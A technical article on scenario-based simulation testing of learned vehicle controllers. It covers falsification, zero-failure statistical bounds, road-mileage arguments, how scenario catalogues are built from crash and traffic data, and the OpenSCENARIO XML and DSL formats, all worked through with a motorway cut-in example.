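# Scenario-based simulation testing and falsification as evidence for learned controllers

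## What simulation tests of a learned controller can show

A learned controller is software that steers a vehicle or aircraft wholly or partly through a function that its developers fitted to data or trained by trial and error. The function is usually a neural network, a long series of calculations that depends on numerical weights, often millions of them. Engineers cannot read those weights as they would read a hand-written braking rule, so they find out what the controller does largely by running it. They do much of this testing in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody and a tester can repeat a situation exactly.

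A test campaign produces a count of runs and a count of failures. Many failures mean that the controller needs more work. A result with few or no failures is harder to interpret. It shows how the controller performed in those runs, but whether it shows anything about untested runs depends on how the tester chose the runs and what one is prepared to assume about the rest.

### A car cuts in

Suppose a learned policy is driving a car along a motorway when another car moves from the next lane into the gap ahead. The policy is part of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, without human supervision. The developers state that they designed the system to operate on dry motorways in daylight at up to 35 metres per second (126 km/h). These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD).

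The system under test is the policy and whatever parts of the vehicle the tester chooses to simulate with it, such as cameras, brakes and tyres. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* that tests of a single component, such as feeding altered images to an object detector, scale well but miss interactions among components. For example, a detector that takes an extra fifth of a second to recognise a car cutting in may pass its own test but leave the planner too little room to brake.

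The simulation also has to be closed-loop, meaning that the controller's actions change what it meets next. If the policy brakes late, the gap shrinks, and the next camera image must show the car ahead as larger. A replayed recording cannot respond this way because the recorded traffic moves as it did around the original driver. If the policy brakes earlier than that driver did, the car behind does not slow down and may drive straight through it. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues left dataset-based simulation out of their survey.

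The test next needs a requirement that a computer can check. "Keep a safe distance" is too vague. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) uses this phrase to show how a functional requirement becomes a technical one when it is restated as a distance in metres. A well-known requirement in aviation is that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. For the cut-in, the requirement is that the distance to the car ahead never drops below 2 metres.

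A scenario describes how a situation unfolds. Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail, because safety experts discuss hazards in words but a simulator runs on numerical values.

- The functional scenario is a sentence: on a motorway, a slower car cuts in ahead of the test vehicle.
- The logical scenario gives each parameter a range. The test vehicle travels at 25 to 35 m/s, the other car is up to 15 m/s slower, it enters the lane 5 to 50 metres ahead, and its lane change takes 2 to 6 seconds. A logical scenario may also carry a probability distribution over these ranges.
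- The concrete scenario fixes every value: 30 m/s, 10 m/s slower, 20 metres ahead, 3 seconds.

A simulator can run only a concrete scenario. Suppose that in this one the policy starts to brake half a second after the car enters the lane, and slows at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 5 metres during the delay and by another 8.3 metres before the speeds match (10² divided by 2 × 6), which leaves 6.7 metres, so the run passes. If the car had entered 15 metres ahead, the same response would have left 1.7 metres, which fails the 2-metre requirement even though the cars never touch.

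### Three questions about failure

The question "Is the policy safe in cut-ins?" combines several questions, which testers answer with different methods. The division used here comes from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021). In its terms, a disturbance is anything in the environment that the tester can vary. A sequence of disturbances, written x, might be the cutting-in car's steering and speed at every time step. The simulator turns x into a run, f(x), which either satisfies or violates the requirement. A function p(x) describes how likely each sequence is in real traffic.

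| Question | Task | Methods | Knowledge of p(x) needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any failure exist? | Find one x for which f(x) violates the requirement (falsification) | Optimisation, path planning, reinforcement learning | None |
| Which failure is most probable? | Among all failing x, find the one with the largest p(x) | The same families, with likelihood added to the search goal, as in adaptive stress testing | Which sequences are likelier than which |
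| How probable is failure? | Compute the total probability of all failing x | Random sampling, or importance sampling when failures are rare | The actual probabilities |

Searching for any failure, finding the most probable failure and estimating the failure rate can give very different pictures of the same policy. A search for any failure might return a car that cuts in 5 metres ahead while travelling 15 m/s slower, which hardly ever happens. The most probable failure might be an ordinary cut-in at 15 metres. Neither result gives the failure rate, because the policy may also fail in thousands of slightly different cut-ins whose probabilities add up. A policy can therefore fail often even if its most probable failure seems unlikely.

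The last column of the table matters as much as the methods, because a failure rate is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. A falsification result is valid even if the tester knows nothing about traffic.

### Why one failure settles more than many passes

A single failing run refutes the claim that the policy keeps its 2 metres in every concrete scenario within the logical one, and anyone with the simulator can replay that run. Corso and colleagues explain that this depends on the type of requirement. A safety property states that some bad event never happens, so one recorded instance disproves it. A requirement that something good will eventually happen, with no deadline, can't be disproved this way, because the good event might still come after the recording stops.

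But the failure must be valid: the scenario has to lie inside the ODD, the simulator has to reproduce the relevant physics, and it has to be reasonable to expect any controller to pass. The 5-metre cut-in fails the last condition, because a car braking at 10 m/s² with no delay would need about 11 metres to shed 15 m/s. Strictly, that run does refute the universal claim, but it would refute it for every controller that relies on its brakes, so it is sensible to narrow the claim. A failure at 15 metres, where a quicker response would have kept the distance, is evidence about this policy in particular.

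However many runs pass, they don't prove the universal claim unless some further assumption links the tested cases to the untested ones. With four parameters and 100 values for each, the logical scenario yields 100 million concrete scenarios, and untested values remain between any two neighbours on that grid. If the other car may also accelerate, brake or hold its speed at each tenth of a second for ten seconds, there are 3 to the power of 100 possible sequences, a 48-digit number and too many to test.

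Smoothness could link tested runs to untested ones. In the worked example the smallest distance was 6.7 metres, 4.7 more than required. If this distance is certain to change by no more than one metre for each metre of change in the initial gap, then this one run shows that the required distance is kept for every initial gap from 15.3 to 24.7 metres, other values being equal. That premise is doubtful for a neural network. The detector may miss the car at 17 metres because of a reflection absent at 16 and 18, and passing runs on either side would not reveal this. Formal verification tries to prove such a link mathematically, from a model of the system.

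Code coverage gives testers of conventional software a rough basis for generalising from the inputs they tested to similar ones. A hand-written rule such as "if the gap is under 15 metres, brake" puts two behaviours on two branches of the program, and a tool can report which lines and branches the tests executed and which they missed. Gaps of 8 and 9 metres take the same branch, which is some reason to expect the program to treat them the same way. This reasoning barely applies to a neural network. The program that evaluates the network typically consists of a few loops of multiplication, addition and a simple threshold, and the computer runs the same loops whatever the input, so one image of an empty road can execute every line. The difference between braking and not braking lies in the weights, which the coverage tool treats as data. Line coverage can therefore be 100% whether the tests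 included a million cut-ins or none.

If the tester draws the runs at random, the passing runs support a claim about how often the policy fails in untested runs, but they don't show that it never fails.

### The bound for zero failures

Suppose each run fails with the same unknown probability r, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all pass is then (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is large, a clean result would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out every r for which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance, so the largest r still standing satisfies

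(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small r, ln(1 − r) is very nearly −r. Hence

r ≈ 3/n.

If a policy handles three thousand random cut-ins without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails in at most about one cut-in in a thousand. To show a rate of at most one in a million with the same confidence, the tester needs three million runs without a failure.

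The number of clean runs needed depends on the formula. Corso and colleagues illustrate the zero-failure case with Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that doesn't account for how rare the failures are. With this bound, supporting the one-in-a-thousand statement would take about 1.8 million clean runs instead of 3,000.

The calculation still works when there are a few failures. With one failure in n runs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two, to about 6.3/n. But a tester who repairs the policy after a failure cannot delete that run and keep the rest, because the repaired policy is a different system and n must restart at zero.

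The 95% means that if the true failure rate r were above 3/n, fewer than one campaign in twenty would finish without a failure. It does not mean that the policy has a 95% probability of being acceptable, which would require a prior belief about r. The bound also requires random, independent draws, and 3,000 near-copies of one cut-in are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. For the same reason, it does not apply to a search for failures that found none, because a search chooses each run based on earlier ones. Such a result may well be more reassuring than a random sample of the same size, but quantifying it requires further assumptions.

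### The mileage argument

The same arithmetic explains why developers of automated cars came to rely on simulation. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock treated every mile on the road as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

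That is the easier case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the same death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. They also calculated that detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers, with an 80% chance of success if the improvement is real, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Google's test cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles with no fatal crash. By the 3/n rule, that record ruled out only death rates more than about 200 times the human rate.

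Commoner events need far less driving. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, 3.9 million clean miles would do.

Later events have supported both halves of the argument. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a statistically significant difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study with a similar result, 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles. However, Waymo says it still has too few miles for a significant comparison of deaths, and it publishes no separate figure for them. Its total is close to the threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold assumes no deaths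 and uses the death rate for all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in a few cities.

More driving also does not solve the problem that learned controllers change with every retraining. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post (Jones 2025), quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini on the premise of the RAND calculation, "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo pools the miles of successive software releases, because splitting them up would reduce statistical power, and relies on a separate assessment before each release to decide whether the new version is ready. Road mileage therefore measures frequent harms after deployment, averaged over versions, and a developer deciding whether to release a new version needs another kind of evidence.

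Simulation supplies test runs quickly, for the exact version in question, and without endangering anyone. Kalra and Paddock listed it among the alternatives to road testing, and Menzel and colleagues proposed scenarios because they judged validation by distance economically unacceptable for higher levels of automation. Zhong and colleagues cite more than 15 billion simulated miles at Waymo alone. The 3/n formula would apply to those miles only if each were an independent draw from real traffic, driven by one unchanged system in a simulator that reproduced every relevant way of crashing. If those conditions held, 15 billion miles without a death would bound the death rate at about one fiftieth of the human rate.

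Most developers do not try to meet the first of those conditions, because miles of empty motorway raise n without testing a single cut-in. Scenario-based testing instead concentrates its runs on the situations that matter. However, cut-ins that the tester chooses are not a random sample of traffic, so their pass rate cannot be used to estimate failures per mile until someone works out how often each of them occurs on the road.

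## How scenario catalogues are built

A scenario catalogue is an organised collection of scenarios that testers choose from when they run simulations. Its builders find scenarios in crash records and recordings of ordinary traffic, or rely on experts to suggest them. They then have to turn a description such as "a slower car cuts in" into gaps and speeds that a simulator can run, and decide what counts as a pass.

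### Crash records

Police reports cover the most crashes. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) sorts American reports from 2004 by what the vehicles were doing just before impact. Its 37 scenarios, compiled for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, account for about 5.9 million crashes that involved at least one car or other light vehicle. The cut-in belongs to the scenario "vehicles changing lanes, same direction", with 338,000 crashes, or 5.7% of the total. Typically, a driver changes lanes in daylight and clear weather, away from any junction, where the speed limit is at least 55 mph. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) revises the list to 36 scenarios in nine groups, one of which is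 lane changes.

Such counts help catalogue builders set priorities, but the order depends on how harm is measured. Lane-change crashes cause only 2.6% of the "functional years lost", a measure that combines early death with disability. Crashes in which a vehicle strays into oncoming traffic without making a deliberate manoeuvre are much rarer, at 2.1% of the total, but cause 7.4% of the lost years.

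A typology built from police crash reports provides functional scenarios but not the gaps between vehicles or their closing speeds, because the officer arrives after the crash. For 65% of the vehicles in the 2004 data, it was unknown whether the driver had braked or steered to avoid the crash.

In-depth studies supply more of these numbers. In the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), investigators document crashes at the scene, as described in *Accident research* by BASt, the German federal highway research institute. BASt runs the study with a research association of the car industry. The teams work around Hannover and Dresden and record more than 2,500 parameters per crash. For many crashes, they also reconstruct the vehicles' paths during the last seconds before impact in a form that a simulator can load.

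In *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025) used 925 of these reconstructions to test automatic brakes at intersections. Their simulator checked every hundredth of a second whether the brake should act. Once it did, the car slowed below its recorded speed, while the other vehicle's behaviour, the obstructed views and the slippery road still came from the recorded crash. These brakes follow hand-written rules, but testers can use the same procedure on a learned controller.

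Every crash database has a rule for which crashes it includes. GIDAS includes only crashes with injuries, and the US Crash Investigation Sampling System includes only crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed, as *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) points out. If a car cuts in 15 metres ahead and the driver behind brakes hard enough to avoid it, neither database will contain the event.

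### Replacing the driver in a recorded crash

Waymo has used reconstructed crashes to simulate what its own system would have done in a human driver's place. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They dropped crashes with missing documents and those on roads that had since changed or had speed limits above 45 mph. They replaced only drivers of ordinary passenger vehicles, not motorcyclists or lorry drivers. This left 72 crashes and 91 drivers, whom the system replaced one at a time. Of these drivers, 52 were initiators, whose surprising action began the crash, and 39 were responders, who had to react to someone else's.

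An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who had commissioned the work or why. The researchers then replaced one of the original drivers with a simulated Waymo car. If the original driver was speeding, a car that keeps to the limit would reach the junction after the other vehicle had gone, leaving no conflict to test. The researchers therefore worked out where the two vehicles would have met if neither had reacted, and shifted the Waymo car's start so that, at its own normal speed, it would reach that point at the same moment as the other vehicle. They also placed it far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, which followed its course without trying to avoid a crash. They ran each case five times and counted the worst outcome.

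| Role of the replaced driver | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe crash | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. The system avoided 32 crashes as responder and needed no emergency manoeuvre in 20 of them.

The perfect score for initiators is limited evidence of safety. The original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across oncoming traffic, and a system that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will avoid such crashes almost by design. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample of the crashes that human drivers start, the 3/n rule would only put an upper bound of about 6% on the system's failure rate in such crashes. The responder results are better evidence of skill in an emergency, but they come from 39 cases.

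A database of human crashes contains situations that human drivers handle badly but leaves out those that people handle easily and a machine may not, such as a shadow that a detector mistakes for a car. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their crashes may not represent the ones that a widely deployed automated system would have. None of their six crash categories is a lane change, so a catalogue built from their crashes alone would contain no cut-ins.

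Crashes of automated vehicles, which California requires testing companies to report, fill part of this gap. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, selected 322 reports from 2018 to early 2024 in which the vehicle was driving itself, and sorted them with NHTSA's revised typology. They found 24 of its scenarios and singled out rear-end and intersection crashes as the most important. The damage was most often at the rear of the automated car, which suggests that other drivers tend to run into it. These scenarios are a useful addition to a catalogue, but the typology covers only the vehicles' movements, so a car hit after slowing for a shadow falls into the same category as one hit after slowing for a pedestrian.

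### Recordings of ordinary traffic

Researchers record traffic to learn how cars cut in when nobody crashes. For the highD dataset, drones hovering above German motorways filmed every vehicle that passed below. The Argoverse 2 datasets come from test cars that recorded their surroundings in six American cities. Software turns both kinds of recording into a track for each vehicle, which is a list of its positions and speeds sampled many times a second.

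A short program can then find the cut-ins by searching for moments when car B enters car A's lane and becomes the nearest vehicle ahead of A, while A stays in its lane. A car that only touches the line can appear to change lanes and change back, so the program also checks that B stays in the new lane for about a second. It then extracts the clip from a few seconds before the lane change to a few seconds after.

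Suppose that in one clip B begins to move sideways at 11.0 seconds, crosses the line at 12.5 and settles in the new lane at 14.0. When B crosses the line, A is travelling at 30 m/s and B is 20 metres ahead of A, travelling at 20 m/s. The program reduces the clip to four numbers: A's speed (30 m/s), how much slower B is (10 m/s), the gap between them (20 metres) and the duration of the lane change (3 seconds). These numbers define the concrete scenario that the policy passed earlier with 6.7 metres left.

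The four numbers depend on how they are defined. If the program read the gap when B began to move sideways, 1.5 seconds before the crossing, it would record 35 metres, because A closes in by 10 metres every second. A simulator that treated 35 metres as the gap at the crossing would test a far easier cut-in than the real one. Driver A's reaction can also make the recorded cut-in look easier. If A saw it coming and braked before B reached the line, the speed difference at the crossing is already smaller. One remedy is to take A's speed from before the sideways movement began. It also helps to rebuild the clip from its four numbers and compare it with the recording. If B braked sharply after entering the lane, the rebuilt clip will not show this, and the scenario needs a fifth parameter.

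With many clips, the builder can give the logical scenario a probability distribution as well as ranges. Fitting each parameter separately is easier, but it can misstate how often values occur together. Suppose 10% of 2,000 cut-ins have a gap below 15 metres and 10% have a closing speed above 10 m/s. If the two were independent, about 20 cut-ins would have both. But drivers avoid pulling out close in front of a much faster car, so the recordings may contain only two. Separate fits would then make the most dangerous combination ten times too common.

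A joint fit avoids this. One standard method, kernel density estimation, places a small smooth bump K at each recorded cut-in xᵢ and averages the bumps:

p(x) = (1/n) × [K(x − x₁) + … + K(x − xₙ)].

The estimate is high where the recorded cut-ins cluster and low where there are few, and it is least reliable for rare cut-ins. If none of the 2,000 recorded gaps was below 5 metres, such gaps could still occur in up to 0.15% of cut-ins under the 3/n rule.

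Recordings can also show how often cut-ins happen. If the 2,000 cut-ins came from 40,000 kilometres of driving, a car meets one about every 20 kilometres, and a tester can convert failures per cut-in into failures per kilometre. This works only if the recording is continuous or a random sample. The motion-forecasting part of Argoverse 2 contains clips that its makers chose for their interesting interactions, so it can show what cut-ins look like but not how common they are.

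Ordinary traffic contains very few crashes, and a drone films only a short stretch of road in good weather. The Second Strategic Highway Research Program, a large American study that ran from 2010 to 2013, partly closed the gap between traffic recordings and crash records by putting instruments in volunteers' own cars. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* uses its data, which range from near-crashes to severe crashes. But people drove these cars too, so the recordings cannot show how other road users behave around a car that brakes when no human would.

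### What experts add

Experts can describe failures that nobody has recorded yet. In STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), a widely used method of hazard analysis, analysts take each of the controller's commands and ask what could happen if the controller omits it, gives it when it should not, gives it too early or too late, or ends it too soon. Analysts who ask these questions about the command "brake" will find the late response to a cut-in. They will also find a scenario without a cut-in, in which the detector reports a car on the empty road ahead and the policy brakes hard with a lorry close behind.

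A fault in perception does not always lead to harm. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, describes how a triggering condition such as glare can make the detector miss a car. If the detector misses it in only one image, the tracking software will probably bridge the gap. If the fault lasts longer, the vehicle may fail to brake, and harm follows only if the traffic situation is also dangerous. Some of the reviewed methods therefore search for triggering conditions, some for dangerous situations, and some for combinations of the two. In the worked example, glare that hides the car for an extra half second uses up 5 metres. The cut-in at 20 metres then leaves 1.7 metres instead of 6.7, so the vehicle fails a test it would otherwise have passed comfortably.

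To find such combinations systematically, builders need a list of what can vary. The most widely adopted list is the six-layer model from PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway automation. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, use it to derive tests. For the cut-in, the layers might contain the following:

- Road geometry: three lanes in a gentle curve.
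- Road furniture and rules: lane markings and a speed limit.
- Temporary changes: roadworks that close the next lane and force cars to merge.
- Moving objects: the car that cuts in and a lorry behind the test vehicle.
- Environment: low sun.
- Digital information: a map that does not yet show the roadworks.

Four options for each of six layers give 4,096 combinations, many of them pointless. A program can discard the impossible ones using an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines which things exist and how they can relate. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes similar pruning. Waymo's scenario language combines types of road user, starting and ending positions, manoeuvres, road features and traffic signals. Waymo removes combinations that are outside the ODD or cannot produce a conflict, such as two cars that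 approach from opposite directions and both turn right.

In Japan's SAKURA project and the international standard ISO 34502, from 2022, analysts derive scenarios from the driving task. They list what can disturb the controller as it perceives the scene, judges what to do and moves the vehicle. Low sun disturbs perception, a vehicle cutting in disturbs judgement because it changes the traffic situation, and a gust of wind disturbs the vehicle's motion. For traffic disturbances, the analysts combine road layouts with the manoeuvres of the test vehicle and surrounding vehicles. They then use recorded traffic to decide which parameter values are reasonably foreseeable.

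Shinde and colleagues start instead with what the system must be able to do. They list 21 behaviours for motorways, cities and freight hubs, including "cut-in response", and combine each with conditions from the six layers to produce families of scenarios. They present the list as an illustration and don't claim it is complete. Deriving scenarios this way takes considerable judgement. For example, their table classes cut-in response as a steering task, but the policy in the worked example responds only by braking. A tester who followed that label might test many variations of the other car's sideways movement but few of its closing speed.

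Experts cannot tell from analysis alone how often a scenario occurs, and they can list only the scenarios they think of. Waymo's programme provides a rare measurement of how much they miss.

### Combining the sources

For its collision avoidance tests, Waymo starts from the combinations that its scenario language produces and checks them against human crash data to confirm that they cover every known type of crash. Near-crash recordings and data from Waymo's own cars supply realistic speeds and accelerations. When the company expands to a new area, it keeps the scenarios that still apply and looks for what is different there. Its cars met groups of more than 20 pedestrians about 50 times as often in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, so Waymo added scenarios in which someone steps out of a crowd. The catalogue for San Francisco and central Phoenix contained over 13,000 scenarios, 48%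 of them with a pedestrian or cyclist.

Kusano and colleagues then compared the catalogue with 419 events from road testing. In each, a test driver had taken over, a simulation showed that a collision would otherwise have followed, and another road user had started the conflict. The catalogue did not cover 106 of these events (25%), even though it was built from years of experience, crash data and systematic analysis to represent such events. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way that the engineers had not foreseen. The 25% is a share of simulated collisions, not of all traffic. The engineers added scenarios for the missed events, but measuring how much the additions helped would require a new set of events.

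Other projects pool scenarios across organisations. PEGASUS combined expert knowledge with recorded traffic and crash data in one database for motorway driving. Safety Pool, which the University of Warwick runs with the company Deepen AI, lets organisations exchange scenarios and use them as common benchmarks. The European SUNRISE project has worked on linking existing databases so that a tester can search several with one query. Pooling lets a small developer use cut-ins that others have recorded, provided that all contributors measure the gap between vehicles at the same point in the manoeuvre.

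Newer catalogues also contain program-generated scenarios. *CrashSim*, the method in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), produces crashes in which the simulated driver forms an intention, notices the danger, reacts and collides. The evaluation compares generated crashes with real ones on reaction times, braking and the mix of crash types. One measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. If crashes were divided only into cut-ins and all others, and cut-ins made up 10% of real crashes and 16% of generated ones, the distance would be 0.06. A low value means that the generated crashes resemble recorded ones and therefore share the records' bias towards human error.

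Developers can also ask a language model to draft scenarios from crash reports or lists of hazards. A fluent draft may still describe something impossible, so it needs checks that do not depend on the model that wrote it. For a drafted cut-in, a program can test whether the scenario runs, whether the car's acceleration is physically possible, whether the conditions lie inside the ODD, and whether the car ends up in the lane ahead. It can also catch near-copies by comparing the four parameters with those already in the catalogue. Judging whether the situation is plausible enough to test is harder to automate and requires recorded traffic or a human reviewer.

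### From a logical scenario to a test case

A test case adds a pass criterion to a concrete scenario. The standard ISO 34505, published in 2025, covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them. Since nobody can run every combination, the tester has to choose which parameters to vary. Kusano and colleagues give the example of a car that pulls out of a driveway. They vary the parked cars that block the view but not the number of lanes, which hardly matters because the system under test drives in the lane nearest the driveway. For the motorway cut-in, similar reasoning would mean varying the gap and closing speed but not the colour of the car, unless the detector turns out to be sensitive to colour.

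ISO 34502 allows two kinds of safety objective. The tester can set a maximum rate of dangerous behaviour or compare the system with a model of a competent and careful driver. Waymo's model represents a driver who is always unimpaired and watching the conflict, as no real driver is, with response times fitted to data from human drivers. When the model replaced the responding driver in reconstructed fatal crashes, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

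The choice of criterion can change the verdict. In the cut-in with a closing speed of 10 m/s, a hypothetical reference driver who reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² closes 14.6 metres of the gap before the speeds match, compared with 13.3 metres for the policy.

| Gap at entry | Left by the policy | Left by the reference driver | Verdict under the 2-metre rule | Verdict by comparing collisions |
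|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 36.7 m | 35.4 m | Pass | Equal |
| 20 m | 6.7 m | 5.4 m | Pass | Equal |
| 15 m | 1.7 m | 0.4 m | Fail | Equal |
| 14 m | 0.7 m | Collision | Fail | Policy better |
| 10 m | Collision | Collision | Fail | Equal |

Only the scenario with a 14-metre gap distinguishes the policy from the reference driver. Waymo's engineers look for such borderline cases. They run the reference model with several response times and add scenarios to any group in which the collision rates of the slower and faster versions do not differ significantly. They see little use in adding many easy cases, because the system and the model would both pass. That assumption is reasonable for slow reactions but doubtful for a learned detector, which may miss a car even in an easy case. Kusano and colleagues leave such failures, along with broken sensors, to other parts of Waymo's safety process.

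Waymo divides the catalogue into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user, and requires the system to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model within each group. Its engineers consider it impractical to require the system to match the model in every scenario, partly because they simulate the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and count only the best result, which gives the model an unfair advantage. Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with pedestrians. However, the system can still pass if it hits a pedestrian whom the model would have avoided, as long as it does better elsewhere in the same group.

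The comparison also begins only at the start of the conflict, when the reference model is given the system's own speed and position, so if the system approaches a crowded crossing too fast, the model starts too fast as well. The test therefore measures only how well the system responds once a conflict has begun, and avoiding conflicts does not improve its result. In one release, the system began to brake earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians instead of passing close by. Simulated collisions increased, although the engineers judged the new behaviour more cautious and the release still met the criterion.

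Waymo's system met the criterion in every group before the company began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. This supports the claim that the system avoided collisions at least as well as the model of an attentive driver in the kinds of conflict tested. The result does not provide a crash rate, because the scenarios in the catalogue are not weighted by how often they occur on the road.

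## Languages for writing scenarios

A catalogue entry such as "a car travelling 10 m/s slower cuts in 20 metres ahead" is still too vague for a simulator because it does not specify where the other car starts, what makes it change lanes or how quickly it moves sideways. Two engineers would fill in these details differently and might get different verdicts on the same policy. A scenario language records the details in a form that a program can read.

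After repairing a policy that failed, a tester needs to rerun exactly the same cut-in, which is difficult with randomly generated traffic. *BA-TRACE* (2026), a test platform for vehicle software, uses a standard scenario format partly for this reason, and also to avoid scripts that work in only one simulator. A readable scenario file also lets outside assessors see which cut-ins are behind a claim such as "the policy passed 500 cut-ins".

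The most widely used formats come from ASAM, the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems. OpenDRIVE describes the road, and OpenSCENARIO describes what moves or changes on it. *The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) explains that a traffic light's position belongs in OpenDRIVE and its switching times in OpenSCENARIO. Another ASAM format, OpenODD, is for specifying the operational design domain (ODD) so that software can check whether a scenario lies inside it.

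OpenSCENARIO is the name of two incompatible languages. They began as versions 1.x and 2.x of one standard, and ASAM separated them to prevent confusion (ASAM, *5 Backward compatibility*). ASAM (2026) released version 1.4.0 of the first, OpenSCENARIO XML, in May 2026. The second, OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language), reached version 2.2.0 in March.

### OpenSCENARIO XML

An OpenSCENARIO XML file contains a storyboard, which divides into stories, acts, manoeuvres and finally events. Each event pairs a trigger, which determines when something happens, with one or more actions. Without the XML tags, the cut-in looks roughly like this:

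```
Init
  test car     lane 1, 30 m/s, under the policy's control
  other car    lane 2, 55 m ahead, 20 m/s
Story > Act > Manoeuvre
  Event "cut in"
    StartTrigger   distance between the cars < 35 m
    Action         other car moves to lane 1 in 3 s, sinusoidal path
StopTrigger        simulation time > 20 s
```

If the test car holds its speed, it gains 10 metres on the other car every second. The distance falls to 35 metres after two seconds, and the other car starts to move sideways. The other car crosses the line 1.5 seconds later, when the distance is 20 metres. This is the cut-in that the policy passed earlier with 6.7 metres to spare.

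To vary the cut-in, the tester replaces the numbers with named parameters and specifies their values in a second file. ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* defines its format. The tester can list fixed values; for example, five gaps and four closing speeds give 20 runs. For random values, the tester chooses a normal, uniform or other distribution, the number of runs and a seed that makes the draws repeatable.

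However, the built-in random distributions treat each parameter separately. In the earlier example of 2,000 recorded cut-ins, this made the most dangerous combination of gap and closing speed ten times too common. A tester can avoid the error by programming a custom distribution or by listing the complete set of values for each recorded cut-in. Tenbrock and colleagues used a similar method to produce more than 340 concrete scenarios. They wrote one template by hand for each type of scenario, and a program filled in the values from the highD motorway recordings.

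The format also has deliberate gaps. According to ASAM's *Introduction*, it includes no behavioural driver models, no advanced vehicle dynamics and no way to express a test verdict. The rule that the policy must keep 2 metres from the car ahead therefore has to be stated elsewhere.

### OpenSCENARIO DSL

An author using the DSL describes what must be true of a run and leaves the software to work out how to produce one. In this sketch, `sut` is the system under test, phases under `serial` follow one another, and actions under `parallel` happen together:

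```
scenario cut_in:
    other: vehicle
    do serial():
        approach: parallel():
            sut.vehicle.drive() with:
                speed([90kph..126kph], at: start)
            other.drive() with:
                lane(side_of: sut.vehicle, side: left, at: end)
                speed([0kph..54kph], slower_than: sut.vehicle, at: end)
                position([20m..60m], ahead_of: sut.vehicle, at: end)
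        enter: parallel(duration: [2s..6s]):
            sut.vehicle.drive()
            other.drive() with:
                lane(same_as: sut.vehicle, at: end)
```

The sketch has no trigger and almost no exact values. It limits the gap at the start of the lane change to between 20 and 60 metres, and any run that respects all the limits is valid. Scenario writers can combine such a scenario with others, for instance by running it in parallel with a rain scenario, or narrow it in a separate file without changing the original. Gamage and Gamage (2026), in *OSC2Runner*, put the typical length of a DSL script at 20 to 50 lines, compared with 150 to 300 in XML. They also note that few tools can run the DSL.

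ASAM lets the makers of simulation software decide which valid runs to produce. A program may generate a single run, a representative selection, or whichever runs meet the tester's goals fastest. The language has no built-in function for probability distributions, though scenario writers can call external code that provides one. One program might therefore place most gaps near 60 metres while another spreads them evenly. The policy's pass rate over 1,000 runs would depend on that choice, which would not be recorded in the scenario file.

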